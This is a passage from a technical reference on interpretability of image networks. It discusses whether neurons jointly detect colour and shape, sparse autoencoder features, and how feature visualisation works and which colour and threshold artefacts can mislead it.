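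This measure describes a whole layer, so it is hard to tell from it what single neurons detect. Suppose a layer has one conjunction detector for every combination of a colour and a shape. An arc then excites the detectors for arcs, a line excites the detectors for lines, and each group responds to the 12 colours in the same way. The relations between colours are the same for both shapes and the average is 1, even though every neuron requires both properties. High values in the first layer are therefore compatible with the filters described in the previous section, which multiply a colour match by a shape match.

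Taylor and Xu make a similar point about a 2018 study by Rafegas and Vanrell, the only earlier work they know of on joint colour and shape coding in these networks. Rafegas and Vanrell examined several colour-selective neurons in the first and last convolutional layers and found that they were also sensitive to the pattern's orientation. This finding can be compatible with independent coding in the first layer, although it seems to conflict with it. If every neuron for vertical red-green edges has a counterpart for vertical blue-yellow edges, single neurons can combine colour and orientation while the layer as a whole treats all orientations alike.

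A low average shows that some neurons in the layer combine colour and shape nonadditively, or at least that neurons with different colour preferences respond unequally to different shapes. Like the nonadditive neurons in the first section, these neurons need not be conjunction detectors. Taylor and Xu state that their result doesn't imply neurons tuned to a single combination, and they consider neurons with varied mixtures of preferences a plausible alternative.

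### Coloured edges in InceptionV1

The most detailed evidence on single neurons comes from InceptionV1. In 2020, researchers sorted the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers into families, using optimised images, dataset examples and the weights between layers. They did this by hand and spent only a few minutes on some neurons, so the families are better treated as a rough guide than as test results.

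Several families of neurons combine colour with a spatial arrangement. Colour-contrast neurons occur in all five layers and respond to one colour beside another, at first mostly pairs of nearly complementary colours such as blue and yellow. Colour centre-surround neurons, which begin in the third layer, respond to one colour in the middle of the receptive field and another around it. From the fourth layer on, neurons often compare a colour with the absence of colour. Some of these are black-and-white detectors, whose large weights are nearly all negative, so almost any colour suppresses them. Boundary detectors in the fifth layer use a change of colour as one of several cues for the edge of an object, mostly regardless of which colour is on which side.

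An idealised colour-contrast filter is a conjunction detector by the definition in this reference. Suppose that its weights are positive on the left half and negative on the right, multiplied by a colour preference of −1 for red, −1 for green and 2 for blue. The responses to a pair of pixels, one from each half, are then:

| Image | Left pixel | Right pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform blue | 2 | −2 | 0 |
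| White beside black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue beside yellow | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An ideal neuron of this kind responds strongly to a blue edge, but not to blue without an edge or to an edge without a hue. Real filters are less exact, and those in the first layer of InceptionV1 are unusually messy, possibly because the training methods of the time adjusted early layers poorly. Neurons close to this pattern are still common, so trained networks do contain detectors for colour and shape together, at least for edges.

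But edges are much simpler than a piece of a digit. Tiny curve detectors appear in the third layer, and curve detectors become prominent in the fourth and fifth, where they form their own families. Researchers have mapped their responses to curves of different orientations and radii, but this does not show whether any of the detectors requires a particular hue. Early shape neurons may also not be strict about shape, since the third layer's line and curve detectors still respond moderately to an incomplete version of their pattern.

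### Where InceptionV1 keeps its colour features

From the fourth layer on, InceptionV1 divides each layer into branches, which apply filters of different sizes in parallel and then join their outputs. The network could therefore detect colour and shape in different branches. Sorting neurons by branch is hard because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes superposition as a possible cause. In superposition, a network represents more properties than it has neurons by assigning each property to a combination of neurons.

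A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover these combinations. It takes the list x of all the responses of a layer at one image position and approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction dᵢ is a fixed combination of neurons, and fᵢ is the amount of it in the current image. There are usually several times as many directions as neurons, but only a few are active for any one image. Training keeps few directions active either by penalising the sum of the fᵢ (an L1 penalty) or by keeping only the k largest and setting the rest to zero. Researchers call these directions features and interpret them with dataset examples and optimised images, as they do neurons.

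*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applies this method to the first five layers. One second-layer neuron that had not fitted into any family separated into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. A two-by-two test of that neuron could have shown a response to colour and an unrelated response to pattern. In the fifth layer, the features' reliance on the branch with five-by-five filters ranged from nearly 0% to about 80%. Curve features were among the most concentrated in that branch, while many others were spread across branches.

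*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) provides more recent evidence on colour from five later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. The autoencoders had 16 times as many features as neurons, with at most 32 active at once. In mixed4d, neurons in the branch with one-by-one filters made up a large part of most colour features. About 40% to 60% of the strength of features for animal parts came from the five-by-five branch. Bozoukov presents these as examples of a trend, not a full classification of the features.

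This division fits how the filters work. A one-by-one filter receives input from only one position in the previous layer's grid, so it cannot assemble a curve from pieces at neighbouring positions, but it can detect colour at that position. The filter can also use the threshold mechanism described in the previous section to combine colour and curve signals that earlier layers computed for the same position, so a colour feature in the one-by-one branch may still depend on shape. GoogLeNet has the same design, and Taylor and Xu found that its later layers represented colour differently for different objects, so the branches evidently do not keep colour and shape independent.

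### One neuron per pair, or separate neurons?

A network could represent coloured shapes without conjunction detectors by having some neurons for colours and others for shapes. For m colours and n shape fragments, this requires only m + n neurons, whereas one neuron per pair requires m × n. With 10 colours and 20 fragments, separate coding takes 30 neurons and pairwise coding takes 200. If the network also has to distinguish five stroke widths, the totals rise to 35 and 1,000. Neuroscientists call the multiplicative growth a combinatorial explosion, and Taylor and Xu cite it as the standard objection to the idea that the brain has a neuron for every conjunction.

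The saving has a cost when there are two strokes in view:

| Image | Separate neurons that respond | Pair neurons that respond |
|---|---|---|
| Pink arc and green line | pink, green, arc, line | pink arc, green line |
| Pink line and green arc | pink, green, arc, line | pink line, green arc |

The separate neurons respond identically to the two images, so no later layer that receives only their outputs can determine which colour belongs to which shape. This is called the binding problem. With 10 colours and 20 fragments, there are 45 × 190 = 8,550 ways to choose two different colours and two different fragments. Each choice gives two images that produce the same responses, for a total of 17,100 images. With three strokes, six arrangements produce the same responses.

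Convolutional networks partly avoid this problem because they have a copy of every neuron at each position. If the pink signal and the arc signal come from the same place, they probably belong to the same stroke. Pooling can still mix up two strokes, as in the previous section, but not in digits with a single ink colour. A network trained on such digits doesn't need 200 pair neurons. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found separate colour and digit neurons.

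Many designs fall between these extremes. A network can have pair neurons only for the combinations that its task requires. InceptionV1 has families of about a dozen neurons that detect the same pattern in different colours or orientations, and these families resemble parts of a grid of pairs. Alternatively, each neuron can respond to many pairs. Eight on-or-off neurons have 256 possible patterns of activity, enough to give each of the 200 pairs its own. But each neuron would then respond to a seemingly arbitrary collection of pairs, such as pink arcs, green corners and blue lines, and the patterns for two strokes would overlap if both appeared at once. No single neuron in such a network would detect pink arcs specifically, even though the layer as a whole would represent them.

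The brain seems to use mixed solutions as well. According to Harris and colleagues, most colour-opponent cells in the primary visual cortex of macaques are also selective for the orientation of both grey and coloured patterns. These cells combine the two properties but do not strictly need both, since grey patterns can drive them. Taylor and Xu cite studies of higher areas with differing results. In one, colour and shape signals added up linearly in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, while another found that they interacted in patches of the macaque brain that specialise in colour. In humans, there is some evidence of nonadditive responses to combinations of colour and orientation from the earliest visual areas. Older theories proposed that attention joins colour to shape, or that cells responding to the same object fire in synchrony. A standard convolutional network has neither mechanism,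 so any binding it does must come from its filters and thresholds.

### "Red" and "triangle", or "red triangle"?

Sparse autoencoders may not reliably show whether a network represents colour and shape separately or together. If a layer represents red and triangles separately, the autoencoder should find one feature for each, but it may instead find a feature for red triangles that exists only because of how the autoencoder was trained.

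To see why, suppose that the layer represents a red triangle as r + t, where r and t are the directions for red and triangle, each of length 1 and at right angles. Two separate features would each be active at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single combined feature in the direction (r + t)/√2 reproduces the same responses at a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. A combined feature also helps an autoencoder that keeps only the k largest features, because it takes one of the k places instead of two. With two colours and two shapes, there are four features either way. But 10 colours and 20 fragments need 200 combined features and only 30 separate ones, so combined features would use up many more of a small autoencoder's limited features.

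*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tests this idea on artificial data made from sets of combined features, in a model with only two hidden dimensions. The results are weaker evidence than the title suggests. A critic argued in the post's discussion that the features the experimenters had in mind were not the true features of the first dataset, and made a similar argument about the second. The experimenters' reply acknowledged that the autoencoder had not really been learning composed features in the first dataset.

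In the discussion, one commenter seemed to see the autoencoder's result as a success. Anders, who was defending the experiment, considered it a failure because researchers use autoencoders to look for the features that underlie the data. Both views are reasonable for different purposes. If red triangles are common and other red things are rare, "red triangle" is a compact description of the images, but it is a misleading description of a network that computes redness and triangularity separately.

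In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more general account. They assume that a network builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, with only a few active for any input. They prove that as autoencoders get larger, they recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common, if the number of active features is set appropriately. Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which requires something like "sidewalktree" plus "no sidewalk".

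One of the two conditions in the theory that matter for colour and shape is that the strengths of the features must vary independently. A single "red triangle" direction describes red triangles exactly only if redness and triangularity always occur in the same ratio. If some red triangles are pale and others vivid, the direction must be combined with another feature to describe them, and it loses much of its advantage. Artificial data in which every feature is either on or off can therefore overstate the advantage that combined features would have in photographs.

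The other condition is that each feature must sometimes occur without the other. Peng and colleagues point out that no method can separate two features that always occur together in the data, as when every 5 is pink and nothing else is. An autoencoder trained on such images could find a "pink 5" feature whether the network contains one conjunction detector or two unrelated sets of neurons.

When features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the theory predicts that small autoencoders merge them into what Peng and colleagues call molecules, and that larger ones separate them again. They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn pieces of text into lists of numbers, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoder had a close match in every larger one. They observed merging directly in features for the first letters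 of a text. In an autoencoder with 2,048 features, the direction for "ab" was a mixture of 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a". To calculate this, they treated the features of their largest autoencoder as the atoms, which assumes that it had found the right features.

The feature for "a" also became harder to find as the autoencoders grew, then returned in the largest. This dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders were allowed as many active features as the largest. A combined feature can therefore result from the chosen limit on active features. A colour-and-shape feature found at only one setting, such as Bozoukov's limit of 32, would need checking at others.

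No one has shown that these results carry over from text embeddings to colour and shape in image networks. The nearest comparison in InceptionV1 involves two shapes. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split its response into two single-curve features and one feature for both curves. With a stronger L1 penalty, the feature for both became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. By the simple calculation above, the opposite should happen if the two curves usually appear together. They may rarely appear together, in which case a combined feature would not reduce the penalty. Repeating the experiment on a feature for pink arcs would require images in which pink and arcs also occur separately.

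## How is an optimised image made, and what does it show of such a neuron?

Feature visualisation turns random noise into one pattern that excites the neuron strongly. If many different noise images turn into a pink arc, there is good reason to suspect that the neuron detects pink arcs. But the hue also depends on how the software represents colour, and the usual settings come from photographs, whose colours are very unlike those of handwritten digits on a black background.

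### The algorithm

Write a(x) for the neuron's response to an image x. Feature visualisation searches for

x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − R(x)

where R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty for properties that ordinary images rarely have. There are far too many images to try them all, so the search follows the gradient, which gives the rate at which the objective rises as each pixel value increases. A typical run has five steps:

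1. Fill the image with faint random noise around mid-grey.
2. Shift, rotate and rescale the image by small random amounts. Call this transformation τ.
3. Pass the result through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and calculate the gradient.
4. Move every pixel value a small step along the gradient: x ← x + η∇[a(τ(x)) − R(x)], where η sets the step size.
5. Return to step 2 with new random amounts, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

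The number of rounds depends mostly on the computing budget. The software library Lucent stops after 512 by default, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000, and *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560. According to *Feature Visualization*, images seem to keep improving as the number of rounds grows exponentially, so a finished image is usually not a true maximum.

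Without any regulariser, the search tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but does not occur in real images. *Feature Visualization* groups the remedies into three families. Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, but they also suppress real edges, which is a problem for pen strokes only a few pixels wide. Random transformations, as in step 2, favour patterns that still excite the neuron when they move slightly. Learned priors restrict the search to images that are realistic according to a second, generative model. These give the most lifelike pictures, but it may be unclear what comes from the neuron and what from the prior. For example, a generative model trained on coloured digits would probably complete a pink arc into a pink 5.

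Settings for photographs can also be too strong for digits. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, changes its size by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A 16-pixel shift is small on a photograph 224 pixels wide, but it is more than half the width of a 28-pixel digit image. The equivalent shift for the digit is 2 pixels.

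Many implementations describe the image as a sum of waves (its Fourier form) and adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. They usually scale the waves so that broad patches develop faster than fine detail. The same images excite the neuron either way, but the search usually has many possible end points, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains that the way an image is represented affects which one the search reaches.

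### One neuron or a whole channel

The response a(x) can be the output of one neuron or the average output of its whole channel. The two objectives give different pictures.

When an image is optimised for a single neuron, only pixels in that neuron's receptive field affect the objective. The arc appears in one place, and the rest of the image stays close to the initial noise. The image therefore shows where in the receptive field the arc must lie. Lucent uses the neuron at the centre of the grid unless the user specifies another.

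When the search optimises a whole channel, every position contributes to the objective. A three-by-three filter fits into a 28 × 28 pixel image at 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so the search fills the picture with arcs. Neighbouring arcs can join into larger figures that no single neuron detects. Zhu and Cangelosi found repeated tiles in their channel images of MobileNet, a small image classifier. They suggest that the tiling may help the network to tolerate changes in pose and scale. A simpler explanation is that the objective rewards the pattern everywhere. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues warn that optimising a channel builds in tolerance to shifts, so the resulting image cannot show whether any single neuron tolerates them.

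Large random shifts can remove the difference between the two objectives. If a neuron's receptive field is seven pixels wide and the image moves by up to 16 pixels in each round, a different patch lies under the neuron each time. Arcs then build up over most of a 28-pixel image, even though the objective contains only one neuron. To learn where the arc must lie, an experimenter should shift the image by at most one pixel.

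### A silent neuron gives no gradient

The search can fail at the first step for a conjunction detector. The neuron described earlier adds a colour signal c to a curve signal s and has a threshold of 1.5. If the initial noise gives c = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the pre-activation is −1.2 and the response is 0. A small change to any pixel leaves the response at 0, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and the image never changes. An additive neuron with the same weights and a threshold of 0 responds to the same noise with 0.3, so its search starts immediately. Researchers who discard neurons with blank optimised images could therefore undercount conjunction detectors.

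The simplest solution is to maximise the pre-activation, c + s − 1.5, which has a gradient even below the threshold. Above the threshold it equals the response, so the same image maximises both. A channel objective can also help, because some of the channel's many positions may be above the threshold by chance.

Both solutions can fail because the neurons that supply c and s also have ReLUs. If both neurons output zero, no gradient reaches the pixels. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) illustrates the general problem with a function that applies ReLU to every pixel value, from −1 for black to 1 for white, and adds up the results. An entirely white image maximises this sum, but gradient ascent leaves any pixel that starts below zero unchanged.

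A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. This restores the gradient, but the search can get stuck. In another example, white scores 0.98 and black scores 0.1, yet a pixel that starts out dark becomes black, because making it lighter lowers the score slightly before raising it.

ProxyGrad uses the ordinary ReLU to calculate the response and the leaky version only to calculate the gradient. For the class neurons of ResNet18, a standard classifier, it raised the average score after 500 steps from about 300 to 330 without regularisation, and from about 100 to 130 with weak blurring and rotation. When the leaky slope was much too large, the images for "poncho" and other classes showed something like animal faces. Changing the gradient can therefore add content to an image, so any arc found in this way should also be checked with the unmodified network.

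The library visual makes a smaller change. During the first 16 rounds, if a ReLU would block the whole gradient for an image, the library lets through the parts that would raise the blocked values. After those rounds, it uses the ordinary gradient.

### How the pink arc emerges

Here is how a run might go for the same neuron, with the pre-activation as the objective. The numbers are invented, and the order of events depends on the settings.

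| What the image shows | c | s | Pre-activation | What an observer may write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey noise | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.2 | nothing |
| A broad pink patch | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.6 | "detects pink" |
| A pink stroke that curves to the right | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | "detects pink arcs" |
| A vivid arc with extra strokes around it | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | "detects a pink 5" |

Colour could well appear first, because low-frequency waves easily produce a broad patch of one hue. The neuron does not respond to this patch at all, so an observer who stops here and writes "detects pink" is wrong. The note in the third row describes the neuron correctly. By the fourth row the signals exceed 1, as ReLU outputs can, and the extra strokes may only be a second arc or a side effect of the regulariser. It therefore helps to save several stages of the run, which Lucent can do, and to record the neuron's actual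 response to each.

### From repeated images to a hypothesis

Researchers then usually reason as follows:

1. Run the search from several different noise patterns and keep all the results.
2. Note what they have in common, such as the same hue, the same fragment and the same position.
3. Note what is missing. For instance, there may be no green arcs and no straight pink strokes.
4. Compare the results with the dataset examples that excite the neuron most.
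5. Propose that the neuron detects pink arcs, and design images to test this.

The third step is the weakest because the search finds maxima and misses images that produce slightly lower responses. If a neuron responds with 1 to a pink arc and 0.95 to an orange one, every run of the search may end with a pink arc. Cadena and colleagues demonstrate this with a model of a complex cell, a type of brain cell that responds to stripes of a particular orientation almost regardless of where the light and dark bands fall. The model gave at least 80% of its maximum response for every position of the bands, yet four of six searches from random starts ended with the same image.

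Runs can also agree because they normally share the same software settings, rather than because of the neuron itself. This matters most for the hue.

### Where the colour comes from

In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together. Common tools therefore let the search adjust three other quantities that are roughly uncorrelated in photographs, then convert them to red, green and blue. An implementation of the method in *Feature Visualization* uses a fixed conversion, which after rounding is

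- red = 0.56 t₁ + 0.19 t₂ + 0.04 t₃
- green = 0.58 t₁ − 0.11 t₃
- blue = 0.58 t₁ − 0.19 t₂ + 0.06 t₃

The first quantity is brightness, the second is the balance between red and blue, and the third is the balance between magenta and green. Another function then compresses the results into the range from 0 to 1, so a pixel with all three quantities at zero is mid-grey.

This changes how fast each colour develops. Let g be the gradient for red, green and blue, and M the matrix of the numbers above. With plain gradient ascent, a step changes the colour (before the squeezing) in proportion to M Mᵀ g, so brightness develops about 13 times as fast as red against blue, and about 56 times as fast as magenta against green. Adam, a widely used optimiser, evens out the steps for different quantities, which reduces these ratios to about 4 and 7.

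The hue can also change. The earlier filter for pink arcs had colour weights of (1, −1, 0), so on plain colour channels each step raises red, lowers green and leaves blue unchanged. With the conversion, the step is proportional to (1, −0.9, −1.3), so blue falls faster than green. The table compares the final colour of the arc for this filter and for one that weights only red, assuming a mid-grey start and enough steps.

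| Colour weights | Plain channels | Converted channels |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | pink (1, ½, ½) | nearly white (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, −1, 0) | rose (1, 0, ½) | nearly red (1, 0, 0) |

The red-only filter responds equally to red, pink, yellow and white. Its optimised arc is pink on plain channels only because green and blue stayed at their initial value of ½. Someone who expected a pink arc would take this as confirmation. The second-row filter responds equally to rose and red, so its two pictures could lead a reader to give the same behaviour two different names.

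The colour statistics of photographs fit coloured digits particularly poorly. The conversion implies a correlation of about 0.91 between red and green, but for equal numbers of pure red and pure green digits on black, with ink on 20% of the pixels, the correlation is −0.11 and blue is always zero. *Feature visualisation More!*, a tutorial, starts to recalculate the colour statistics from CIFAR-10, and one can do the same with digits. A discussion of the original code, *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, mentions three ways to obtain the conversion from the covariances of the colours. With plain gradient ascent, the choice between them makes no difference because M Mᵀ is the same for all three. But a conversion based on red and green digits would never change blue, so it would hide any response to blue.

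The input scaling can also shift colours. Lucent applies the standard scaling for ImageNet networks unless the user turns it off or supplies another. If the digit network was trained on unscaled values between 0 and 1, the colour that reaches it as black appears in the optimised image as (0.49, 0.46, 0.41), a brownish grey, and the pink of the example appears as (0.71, 0.57, 0.52), a dull beige.

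Colour in the background of an optimised image can come from the filter's weights or from the conversion of the colour channels. The filter for pink arcs has negative template weights at the centre of the patch and in two corners, where red lowers its response and green raises it. On converted channels, its optimised image is therefore a red arc with cyan beside it. The green part of the cyan reflects the filter's weights, and the blue part comes from the conversion. This image gives a pre-activation of 6, compared with 3 for a red arc on black and 1.5 for a pink arc on black. Half of the 6 comes from the cyan, which never appears in the black backgrounds of the training images.

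### Controls for the hue

The most direct control is to repeat the search with a different colour representation and a different starting colour. In the table above, the results with plain and converted channels match only in showing full red for both filters and no green for the second, which are the preferences in the weights. Starting from black would also turn the red-only filter's pink arc red.

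A grey-only search, which keeps red, green and blue equal at every pixel, shows how strongly a neuron can respond without hue. The best grey image excites the red-only filter as much as the best colour image does, so the pink was irrelevant. The filter with weights (1, −1, 0) has a pre-activation of 0 for every grey image, so its response depends on hue. If colour strengthens a neuron's response but isn't required for it, the best grey response would fall between 0 and the best colour response.

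In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a network that predicts brain activity to optimise images for the predicted response of a brain region that prefers faces. The colour version had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture, but it scored 0.343, hardly more than the grey version's 0.339. They attribute the texture to colour tripling the number of values the search can adjust. Someone who saw only the colour version might have concluded that the region prefers pink.

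More restarts help only with differences that come from the noise. On plain channels, a filter that ignores blue leaves the blue noise unchanged, so variation in blue between runs is a sign that blue is irrelevant. On converted channels, every run removes the blue even though the filter ignores it, so ten red arcs made with the same settings are no better evidence about blue than one.

### Searching for different images on purpose

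Diversity methods address the weakness of restarts by searching for several images at once and rewarding differences between them. For n images, Cadena and colleagues maximise

Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ × the smallest distance between any two of the images

P is a model of natural images, α sets the importance of realism, and λ sets the importance of variety. Variety is measured by the smallest distance between any two images, because the average distance can be large even when the images form two groups of near-copies. For each neuron, λ is the largest value that keeps the average response above 90% of the maximum.

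In one layer of VGG-19, this at least doubled the smallest distance for every neuron and increased it up to a hundredfold for some. One neuron detected a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field and tolerated many sizes and colour combinations. A single optimised image would have shown only one of those combinations, and the neuron's name might have included its colour. For a suspected pink-arc neuron, one could similarly optimise for images that differ in hue. If orange and white arcs also reach 90% of the maximum, "pink" is too narrow. If no other colours reach 90%, they may still reach 80%.

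*Feature Visualization* uses a simpler measure of variety, based on which channels are active together in each image. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the ordinary optimised image had eyes and downward curves and looked like the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed mostly to detect a fur texture. Dataset examples supported this, including a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Optimising for variety can also add unrelated objects. A new hue may therefore have appeared only to make the images different, so it is important to check that it excites the neuron.

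Multifaceted visualisation gets variety from the dataset instead. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) sort the images that excite a neuron into groups, average the 15 images nearest the centre of each group, and start the search from that average. For a class neuron that detects bell peppers, this produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, whereas a search from noise tends to mix colours and repeat fragments.

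This method is almost circular when each digit has only one colour. If the neuron responds most to 5s and every 5 is pink, the average already contains a pink arc before the search begins, so finding one at the end is little evidence that the neuron needs it to respond. Starting from digits with random colours would avoid this.

### Recent variants

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies much the same search to new kinds of network. Zhu and Cangelosi use the same procedure for convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. Bladon and Bent subtract the average response of all other brain regions from the target region's response, because many patterns excite several regions. The same subtraction could mislead in a network that also has separate neurons for pink and for arcs. A pink arc excites those neurons too, so the search may avoid the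 pattern that the chosen neuron responds to most.

Bladon and Bent ran the search five times for each region, and the image with the highest response was not clearly the most face-like. They recommend choosing representative images by eye, and they disclose that one image in their grid of results is a substitute, chosen because it was the clearest face their procedure had produced. Choosing by eye is sensible for an illustration but risky for evidence, because someone who expects a pink arc will pick the run with the clearest one. Showing every run with its response is safer when making a claim about a neuron.

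Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for replacing the single best image with a sample of plausible ones. If p(x) is the probability of an image in the natural world, they sample from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β a(x))

A larger β gives more weight to images that excite the neuron. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, produces the samples. The method was applied to sparse features of the vision model DINOv3. Unlike ordinary feature visualisation, it shows a range of typical inputs, including some that produce less than the maximum response.

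Under this formula, an image with p(x) = 0 also has q(x) = 0, however the neuron responds to it. If p describes a training set in which every 5 is pink and no other digit is, the samples cannot include a green 5 or a pink 3. A pink detector and a pink-arc detector would therefore both produce pink 5s. The older method creates artefacts, but it can produce images unlike the training data, such as a pink stroke with no digit around it.

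## Can the optimised image tell "both are needed" from "each one helps"?

The optimised image cannot distinguish these two cases. A neuron that needs both pink and an arc can have exactly the same optimised image as a neuron that each property merely helps to activate. The two neurons may differ only in their bias, and changing the bias shifts the pre-activation by the same amount for every image, so the same image still produces the highest value.

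### Why the bias drops out

Let h(x) be the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs for an image x, and let t be its threshold. The pre-activation is h(x) − t, and the difference between two images x and y is

[h(x) − t] − [h(y) − t] = h(x) − h(y)

The threshold is the same constant for every image, so it affects neither which image scores higher nor the gradient. Two searches that maximise the pre-activation, one with a threshold of 0 and the other with 1.5, therefore produce identical images at every step if they start from the same noise and use the same settings and regulariser. ReLU does not help to tell the two cases apart, because it keeps the order of all images above the threshold.

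The neuron from the earlier examples adds a colour signal and a curve signal, each with a weight of 1. At a threshold of 0 it is an additive neuron, and at 1.5 it is a strict conjunction detector. The same pink arc activates it most strongly at both thresholds.

The two neurons do respond to that arc with different strengths, 2 and 0.5, but the size of a response is hard to use as evidence by itself. Halving a neuron's output and doubling the weights that later layers apply to it would not change the network's predictions.

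A blank picture is also weak evidence that both features are needed. In the earlier example, noise with signals of 0.1 and 0.2 left the conjunction detector silent. The same noise would leave the neuron silent at a threshold of 0.5, even though pink alone or the arc alone would excite it.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has colour strength a and shape strength b, with a² + b² = 1. The equation represents a fixed limit, such as a regulariser's limit on contrast, so more of one property means less of the other. The table compares five neurons.

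| Response | Colour only (1, 0) | Both (0.71, 0.71) | Shape only (0, 1) | Best image | Conjunction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| a + b with a threshold of 1.2 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| a × b | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | −1 |

The index in the last column compares images in which each property is either absent or at a strength of 0.71. This makes the test fair, because removing one property doesn't change the strength of the other.

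Squaring the sum gives (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab = 1 + 2ab, so the sum and the product are largest for the same image. The threshold of 1.2 then turns the additive neuron into a strict conjunction detector, since neither property alone can contribute more than 1. Any threshold from 1 up to 1.41 would do the same without changing which image is best.

Unequal weights change the image but don't make it easier to interpret. A neuron that computes 2a + 0.5b has its best image at (0.97, 0.24), a vivid pink with a faint arc. With a threshold of 2, the neuron requires the arc, because full pink alone gives a response of 0 and the best image gives 0.06. Someone who sees only the image may still conclude that the arc is optional, because its proportions reflect how much each property adds to the sum, not whether the neuron can respond without that property.

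The optimised image provides better evidence about either-or neurons. Optimising an image for max(a, b) produces a pink patch in some runs and an arc of no particular colour in others. If runs from many different starting points all produce a pink arc, the neuron is probably not an either-or neuron.

Not every either-or neuron would be identifiable in this way. Subtracting a conjunction detector from an additive neuron, as in the earlier construction, gives a response of min(a + b, 1), which reaches its maximum of 1 everywhere on the circle. A search that starts with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 raises both strengths equally and stops at about (0.45, 0.55). The result is a pale pink arc, although pink alone would have been enough. Asking for varied images, for example with the diversity methods described earlier, should produce some with only one of the properties. A pink arc in every run is therefore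 moderate evidence against an either-or neuron if the experimenter has tried hard to find alternatives, but it is not evidence for a conjunction over a sum.

The example also assumes that more of one property means less of the other. But a single stroke can be fully pink and fully curved, and if the budget allows a = 1 and b = 1 together, even max(a, b) has a maximum there.

### Where a bias does change the picture

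The argument applies only to the neuron's own bias. Biases in earlier layers act before the signals meet, and they can move the peak. Suppose that the colour signal is max(0, a − u), the curve signal is max(0, b − u), and the neuron adds the two:

| Earlier threshold u | Colour only (1, 0) | Both (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.21 |

The best image has both properties at u = 0.2 but only one at u = 0.6, where half-strength pink and a half-strength arc produce little response. The change happens at about u = 0.41. A neuron that adds its inputs can therefore produce the same kind of images as an either-or neuron, so seeing only one property per image does not rule out an additive neuron.

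A channel objective that averages the responses after ReLU is another exception. Suppose the search can produce either two arcs that each give a weighted sum of 1, or one arc that gives a weighted sum of 2. At a threshold of 0, both pictures score 2. At a threshold of 0.5, the two arcs score 1 and the single arc scores 1.5. The neuron's threshold can therefore affect how many arcs the picture contains and how vivid they are. This is little help in practice, because the regulariser and the random shifts affect the same things.

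Real searches also stop at local peaks. A search on max(a, b) that starts at a = 0.3 and b = 0.2 increases only the colour and never finds the arc, so one run makes the neuron look like a plain colour detector. More runs help with this, but they can't reveal the threshold, because it doesn't affect any of them.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove a much more general result in *Don't trust your eyes*. Suppose we know which images excite a neuron most and least, and how strongly it responds to each, and we want to predict its response to a new image. If the responses run from 0 to 1, a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Without knowing much more about the neuron, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error, because for any neuron there is another with the same extremes for which the predictions fail. No method can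 even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the new response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

This remains true if one knows that the function is monotonic, meaning that increasing an input never lowers the response. The pink-arc problem is a small instance. Let a and b vary independently from 0 to 1:

| Response | Neither | Both | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
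| a × b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| min(a, b) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| max(a, b) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four functions are monotonic and match at both extremes, but their responses to pink alone cover the whole range.

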